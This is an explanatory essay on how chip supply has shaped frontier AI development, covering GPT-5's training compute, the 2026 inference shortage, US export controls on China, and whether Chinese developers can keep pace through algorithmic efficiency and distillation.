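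Altman also said that OpenAI was no longer "compute-constrained", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He was talking about developing models, not serving them, so this need not contradict his statement about running out of GPUs.

### Why did GPT-5 use less compute?

OpenAI roughly followed a convention of increasing training compute a hundredfold with each whole number in the GPT series until it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, although nobody outside OpenAI knows either figure.

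Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good attempts. For most language models, pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate is rough and based on limited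 data, and the saving varies from test to test.

This explains how OpenAI could afford to use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and get a better model still. Epoch AI gives several reasons:

- Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more time and compute on a larger model.
- It needs high-quality tasks and data, which people have to design and collect.
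- OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been better at programming for some time, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI took the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model. Going further would have required post-training data it did not have, or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run. Hardware is therefore part of the explanation, because it limited experiments. Lower running costs may have been another motive, but Epoch AI is less sure, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to teach a smaller, cheaper one.

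Larger models were also a commercial disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was a "big disaster" for OpenAI.

A GPT-5 that kept to OpenAI's old convention was out of reach in early 2025, much as a dense version of GPT-4 had been in 2022. Transformer puts the pre-training for such a GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP. That would have taken about 350,000 H100s for 95 days at 35% utilisation, or nine tenths of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. The company would have had to suspend most of its research and turn away most of its users, or let the run go on for a year. For both models, OpenAI had a design that needed less compute and that it had good reason to prefer.

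Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which came from one of these large runs, did not clearly beat smaller competitors.

### GPT-6 and its rivals

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Developers had been increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, any large increase in post-training would require a large increase in total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It added that the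 prediction might be wrong if text or post-training tasks ran short.

The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was the company's first run on that many GPUs, but would not discuss the model's size or architecture. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a similar number, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The article in one place calls them 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 GPUs.

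"Largest" could mean the most chips rather than the most FLOP, but a smaller FLOP total is unlikely given the chips used. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, two and a half times as many as an H100. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 95 days and 1.4 × 10²⁷ in six months.

The length of Astra's training run is a guess. Altman said on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at the Texas site. Alan D. Thompson (2026), in *GPT-6*, takes this model to be Astra. OpenAI was showing Astra to officials in Washington by the end of July, so if Thompson is right, the run lasted four months or more. However, Altman may have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI finished in March.

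| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | Ten times GPT-4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's argument |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Perhaps 7 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ | The calculation above |

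The figure for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Mark Chen, who helps lead OpenAI's research, told Big Technology that the model's name fitted the trend for a tenfold increase, but he was counting efficiency improvements as well as compute. Epoch AI thought the model had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and presumably a smaller share of what it had by the time of the training run. Huang says the plan is to deploy 400,000 GPUs for later models.

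Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest training run whose size is known. Developers rarely publish their training compute now, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 could well have used more. The developers' chip counts give some idea of how large a run was possible. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. If each had used a fifth of its chips for one 95-day run at 35% utilisation, DeepMind would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Anthropic about 7 × 10²⁶.

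xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably had the fewest chips of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Yet it had carried out the largest known run that summer. If chip supply had been deciding the size of everyone's runs, the companies with two or three times as many chips should have been well ahead of it. They may have been, in secret, but OpenAI's choice of a small GPT-5 suggests that they simply had other uses for their hardware.

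The size of individual data centres is no longer much of an obstacle to training models at this scale. In December 2025, Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size a month. It could have repeated a run of GPT-4.5's size in about two weeks, and one of Grok 4's size in about a month. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice the Atlanta site's capacity by the end of 2026, and another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

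### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowance faster at busy times of day, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of its programming tool had said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks (Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*).

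Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI hardware, told the magazine that flat rates work badly for AI because a customer who uses a model ten times as heavily costs about ten times as much to serve. If ten times as many people each use it ten times as heavily, the company needs close to 100 times the compute. He thought that the companies could have raised prices until demand fell, but that they preferred to ration use so that everyone got some.

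In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports talking to several leading developers that spring who worried that they had not spent enough. Some had failed to secure the electricity, chips or data-centre leases, which is a supply problem. Others had not foreseen how quickly demand would rise, and this forecasting mistake became a shortage only because new capacity takes so long to arrive.

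Anthropic was short of compute partly by choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company bought too much compute and demand fell short, "no hedge on earth" could save it from bankruptcy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that he had signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than overbuy. When Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, which suggests that at least one competitor had spare chips or wanted customers to think it did. Anthropic later rented capacity from SpaceX, which had built more data centres than it needed for its own models.

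OpenAI had to make cuts as well. That spring it began to close Sora, its video generator, while use of its programming assistant Codex climbed to four million developers a week. Altman said on 2 April the company had to concentrate its compute and staff on the next generation of automated researchers, and added, "It's always about compute." He compared the decision to OpenAI's choice years earlier to end its robotics work and put everything into GPT-3. Brockman gave the same reason in September, saying OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose which projects to keep.

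OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video model, is the clearest example from 2026 of a developer giving up a line of models partly for lack of chips. Closing it left more hardware for language models, though, and compute may not have been the only reason. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman presented the move away from video as a judgement that text models were the better route to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI might have kept both with unlimited chips, but if it believed this, it would have favoured text models anyway.

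### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla tried to work out whether the shortage would get worse. Their essay, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), compares the number of tokens that existing chips could write each second with the number that people want. It goes through these steps:

1. Every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip in the world is assumed to run the same model, Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, in racks of 72, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.
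2. To answer a request, a rack first reads the whole prompt at once, and the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast it can do so. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and here memory speed is the limit, as it was for GPT-4.
3. Suppose that a GB200 rack serves B users together, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds, and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5 × B. The rack can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the job takes.
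4. Adding users helps at first, because they share each trip to memory. At 869 users both times are about 1.3 seconds, and beyond that point the rack writes no more tokens however many people it serves. A more detailed version of the calculation gives 640,000 tokens a second per rack.
5. Real racks are slower. To match 111 measured tests, the model has to assume that racks reach only 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. That reduces the figure to 400,000 tokens a second.
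6. The world's 27,000 GB200 racks can then write about 11 billion tokens a second. Adding 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks brings the total to about 20 billion.

Longer prompts reduce the total sharply, because a model has to refer back to everything it has read:

| Length of prompt | Typical use | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
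| 25,000 tokens | Programming agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long sessions with agents | 500 million |

Emberson and Sevilla estimated growth from the chips' total arithmetic speed, which was increasing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and their total memory speed, which was increasing by a factor of 4.1. In the long run, whichever grows more slowly limits output, so they expected capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

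Demand is much harder to measure. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and one estimate for all providers was about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing roughly tenfold a year. They include the tokens that models read, which far outnumber those they write.

Emberson and Sevilla also estimated demand from programmers' usage and budgets. Meta's employees were using about a million output tokens each per day, and some Apple engineers had budgets that would each buy 25 million a day from a model like Kimi K2.6. If the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI every day used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

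The date of a shortage depends heavily on which of these measures is used. At eight input tokens per output token, 5 billion tokens a second includes about 570 million output tokens. Existing chips could generate 35 times that many in response to short prompts. Even if demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold, supply would keep up for about three more years. But if all programmers worked like Apple's heaviest users, with very long prompts, their demand would already be eight times more than the chips could produce.

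Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They did not know how large the models behind the reported tokens were, or how closely Kimi K2.6 resembles the leading closed models. Prices changed during the period, which affects demand. They also left out improvements in efficiency, which let smaller models do work that once needed large ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes essays in this series as informal and as the views of their authors, not of the organisation.

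The estimate also makes two other simplifications that matter for explaining Anthropic's limits. It assumes every chip is used for inference, though developers use about half of theirs for research. It also assumes demand is constant through the day, though users all want answers during the same working hours. A company can therefore run out of chips every afternoon even if the yearly average shows a surplus.

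Later figures on supply are somewhat more encouraging. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing speed. That growth is faster than the essay's assumption for supply, but less than half its estimate for demand.

### Does inference take chips from training?

Inference has taken a larger share of compute. At OpenAI, the share used for research and training fell from roughly 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025, but total compute grew so quickly that the amount used for research and training still rose. Epoch AI estimates, from projections leaked to the press, that spending on this compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and training, spending on them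 would be nearly three times what it was in 2025.

Growth like this makes it hard to argue that serving users has left too few chips for training. Users also pay for a good part of the hardware, so a developer that turned them away to free chips for a bigger training run would have less money to rent chips the following year.

Final runs would also be easy to protect in a shortage, because they take up so little of the research budget. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on every final run in 2024 by cutting the rest of that budget by about a tenth. It did not, which suggests that it valued another dollar of experiments at least as highly as another dollar of final training.

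A shortage is therefore most likely to do damage at the experiment stage. For example, according to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, OpenAI apparently lacked the compute or the time to test the new post-training methods on a larger model. If compute was lacking, chips would have been a binding constraint under the definition used for GPT-4, even though OpenAI had enough of them for the final run. But outsiders can't tell how much of the difficulty was due to compute and how much to the deadline.

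Post-training also makes inference part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a very large number of attempts at each task, which is the same kind of work as answering users and also depends on memory speed. A shortage of chips suited to inference therefore now slows part of training directly.

Companies can reduce the competition for chips between training and inference by scheduling work at different times of day. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If a developer used a third of a training run's chips to serve users for eight hours every day, the run would lose a ninth of its chip time. Inference would then cause a short delay, extending 95 days of training to 107.

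Developers complained about compute throughout 2026. Kim quotes Brockman in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* as saying "There's not going to be enough compute". Neither he nor Altman named a language model that OpenAI had delayed, shrunk or withheld for lack of chips. Brockman came close when the Stratechery interviewer suggested that trouble getting started with new Nvidia hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time, and that the hardware was now working. He answered "Yes, yes" and changed the subject to OpenAI's own chip designers. He may have been agreeing only that the hardware now worked. If he was agreeing to all of it, the problem was getting new machines to run properly, which more of the same machines would not have solved.

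The better-documented delays had nothing to do with chips. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems. According to Alan Thompson, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for many customers in June 2026.

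## Can developers with fewer chips keep up?

Developers with fewer chips have stayed within months of the leaders but have not overtaken them. Most of the evidence comes from China, because the United States has restricted sales of the best accelerators to Chinese companies since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on hardware supply, since they took effect on known dates and did not apply to American developers. The experiment is imperfect because the rules kept changing and many chips reached Chinese developers anyway.

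### What could Chinese developers buy?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence, and it has usually refused licences for China. Its first rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A year later the bureau changed the thresholds to cover these chips too. It also extended the licence requirement worldwide to companies headquartered in the restricted countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains.

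| In force from | Change | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips with fast arithmetic and fast links | No A100 or H100; A800 and H800 still on sale |
| November 2023 | Speed of links no longer matters; Chinese companies' foreign branches need licences too | No A800 or H800; Nvidia later offers the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20 sales stop until Washington relents that summer |
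| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips below a set speed | H200 possible, newer Blackwell chips still out of reach |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Limits on renting as well as buying |

The speed limit in the January 2026 rule is a "total processing performance" of 21,000. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The H200 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell chip about 40,000. The American government evidently considered the chips scarce. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers must also certify that exports will not delay any American order, and they may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as they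 ship to American customers.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes this loophole for "significant" volumes of compute, except when the customer uses them for commercial recommender systems such as those in online shops. Data centres already serving customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers chips likely to be diverted. It came too late to affect any of the models discussed below.

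### DeepSeek-V3 and its 2,048 chips

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and did what OpenAI had not done for GPT-4, which was to publish the hardware. Its technical report gives 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went on pre-training. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

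6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is also the figure in Epoch AI's database. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. The scores in the table come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hardware figures | Leak | Developer |
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s | 2,048 H800s |
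| H100-equivalents | About 7,900 | 2,048 |
| Length of the run | 90 to 100 days | About 54 days |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Capabilities index | 126 | 133 |

DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35%, measured against the H800's 16-bit speed. That is much the same as the leaked figure for GPT-4, although DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. To cope with the H800's slower links, a result of the export rules, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (about 15%) for moving data around. It also designed the model to send each token to at most four servers.

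At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Newspapers often quoted this as the cost of the model, although DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. At Z.ai, final runs used about 12% of research and training compute. If DeepSeek's share was the same, its total was around 23 million chip-hours, equivalent to only about 2,600 H800s running for a year.

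DeepSeek had more than 2,048 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s. Those H800s alone could have completed a training run of GPT-4's size in about 70 days at the utilisation DeepSeek achieved. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek chose to use most of its compute for other things, much as OpenAI does. DeepSeek-V3 is also weak evidence of how a developer would fare under a complete ban, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023.

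Other Chinese developers trained models at GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and, less reliably, 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on accelerators it designed itself. So the controls did not prevent GPT-4-sized training runs. But by mid-2025 xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 14 times as much compute as GLM-4-Plus, and no Chinese developer is known to have trained a model on a comparable scale.

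Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, may have come closer in 2026. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the first model with public weights larger than GPT-4 reportedly was, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But its size alone does not show how much compute was used to train it.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Members of Moonshot's team, answering questions on Reddit in November 2025, said they trained on H800s and had fewer and worse chips than American developers. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to the next generation of research, while his own team used most of its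 compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

These people had an incentive to complain, because a shortage excuses a weaker model and helps win support from the Chinese government. But Lin's account fits what happened in the United States during the shortages of 2023 and 2026, when companies ran inference on chips that researchers wanted.

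DeepSeek has come closest to admitting that a particular model was too small. Its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 says the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and that the company plans to increase pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's total. DeepSeek did not say why it used so little compute. If the reason was a lack of chips, the shortage made the model smaller than DeepSeek would have liked.

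The best-known delay involves the successor to DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that caused a sensation in January 2025. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that the company returned to Nvidia chips after persistent technical faults. The newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labelling. The Information had reported earlier that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. Export controls probably contributed to the delay, since DeepSeek would presumably not have tried to train on Huawei's chips if it had had plenty of Nvidia's. Chinese industrial policy probably contributed too, and problems with the model itself may have.

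When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end compute for inference limited how many people it could serve with the larger version, V4 Pro. It also said prices should fall once new Huawei machines arrived.

### How many months behind?

The leading Chinese models are nearly all open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, while the leading American models are closed. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore mostly measure the gap between Chinese and American models. Their estimates of this gap differ by a factor of about four, largely because they treat uncertainty differently and include different tests.

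Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because an open model counts as level if it wins in just 5% of random resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. The open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

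Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. In this comparison, a difference of up to one point counts as a tie.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to count the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model's weights with the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. The lag was only about 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

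The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine sets of tasks, some never published. It used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind.

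| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese and American models | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, best open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3 | When its weights came out | 95 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers cannot tune their models to those tests. The size of the gap also depends on the skill. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Days later, British and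 American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so on 20.

Still, a lag of three to eight months is small beside the difference in hardware, and it has not obviously grown. On another Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) put DeepSeek-V3 almost ten months behind in December 2024 and the open models of 2026 about two to three and a half months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that company's main index at its launch, two points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs and released seven weeks earlier.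 *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Kimi's result suggests that the number of chips alone does not decide how good a model is.

### Why the comparison is not clean

Chinese developers had more chips than the export controls suggest. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and others bought H800s in bulk while they could. Smuggling added to the total. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so that is enough for roughly a million H100s, close to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The chips were probably spread across many companies, most of which do not train frontier models. *Commerce moves to place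 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

Renting also appears to have been a substantial business. According to the same summary of SemiAnalysis's work, customers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the November 2026 rule made renting illegal. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training home and run finished models overseas. The next year or two may therefore be a better test of a shortage's effect than the last four.

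American export controls explain only part of the hardware gap between Chinese and American developers. Chinese developers have much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. In 2025, the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products in order to help domestic chipmakers.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on answers written by a better one. The rival has already trained the larger model and run the experiments behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has said that K3 owed its gains to original changes in the model's design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes K3.1 Pro as proof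 of this, since Moonshot improved the model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. That is suggestive, but Moonshot could have used material it already had. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives a more specific explanation, that Moonshot kept essentially the same base model and used much more compute for reinforcement learning, so the company evidently had chips to spare for this, whatever it learned from Claude.

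If distillation explains much of the Chinese results, a developer with few chips can follow closely but would struggle to lead, because it needs a more advanced model to copy. Published methods also help it follow. DeepSeek did not have to invent the transformer or the mixture of experts, both of which researchers at Google did much to develop. But DeepSeek publishes its own methods in detail too, and American developers can apply them with many times as many chips.

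### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Better methods let a developer get more out of each FLOP. Researchers express this with a simple formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with 3.3 × 10²⁴, so its methods must have been at least 6.4 times as efficient. The two models were released 21 months apart, which implies that efficiency doubled at least every eight months. However, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, and counting from then gives a doubling time of at most about ten and a half months.

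The best-known estimate in the literature is also eight months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text, and added terms that let both count for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

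On that estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months (confidence interval 17 to 47) to match the leader's model. Chinese developers have been much quicker. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. Six and a half months earlier, Grok 4 had scored 147 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times as much. General progress in methods over that time should have cut the compute needed by less than half.

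Part of the difference may be error, since Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. xAI may also have used its compute inefficiently. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 points with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times Kimi K2.5's total. Even an 11-fold gap is far more than six months of ordinary progress can explain. Distillation and tuning to public tests probably account for some of the rest, while the rise of reinforcement learning helped all developers.

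Ho and colleagues' estimate may not describe recent progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and another group of colleagues combined results from many tests and found rates of progress higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, a figure they took from the 2024 study, came from. They trained small models with and without the important inventions of the period, and these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. According to the literature, inventions they had not tested added another factor of less than ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

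Most of the gain from better methods came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer. In experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating that growth to frontier scale gives an estimated total gain of 6,930 times. Methods have therefore improved far more slowly for small models than the headline rate suggests.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters in a shortage. Suppose two methods do equally well at some small amount of compute, and that at every larger scale the old method needs C^1.25 times that amount to match what the new one does with C times. The new method's advantage is then C^0.25, which is tenfold for a run 10,000 times larger than the starting point and a hundredfold for one 100 million times larger. A university with only enough compute for the smaller run gets a tenth of the benefit of the larger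 one. But a developer such as DeepSeek, with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, loses little, because its advantage is smaller by a factor of only 6.4^0.25, or about 1.6.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency lets developers with few chips reach a level that used to be too expensive for them, but also lets developers with many chips go further. The follower can match last year's best model, but by then the leader has applied the same methods to a larger run. The gap closes only if extra compute no longer improves models much, or if the leader does not use it. OpenAI temporarily held back its extra compute when it made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, which benefited Chinese developers.

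On the pessimistic view, followers will also find fewer new methods of their own, because researchers have to test ideas at large scale to know whether they work. OpenAI's spending supports this, since final training runs take up only a small part of its research budget. Lin's complaint about Alibaba was also about research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pre-training methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the methods that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Yet half of the 36 could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, his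 count gives every invention equal weight, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, one or two inventions matter more than all the others combined.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well researchers can substitute for compute. They gathered data on staff, wages, research compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. Economists call the measure of this the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips, but if it is near 0, they cannot help without more chips to run experiments on.

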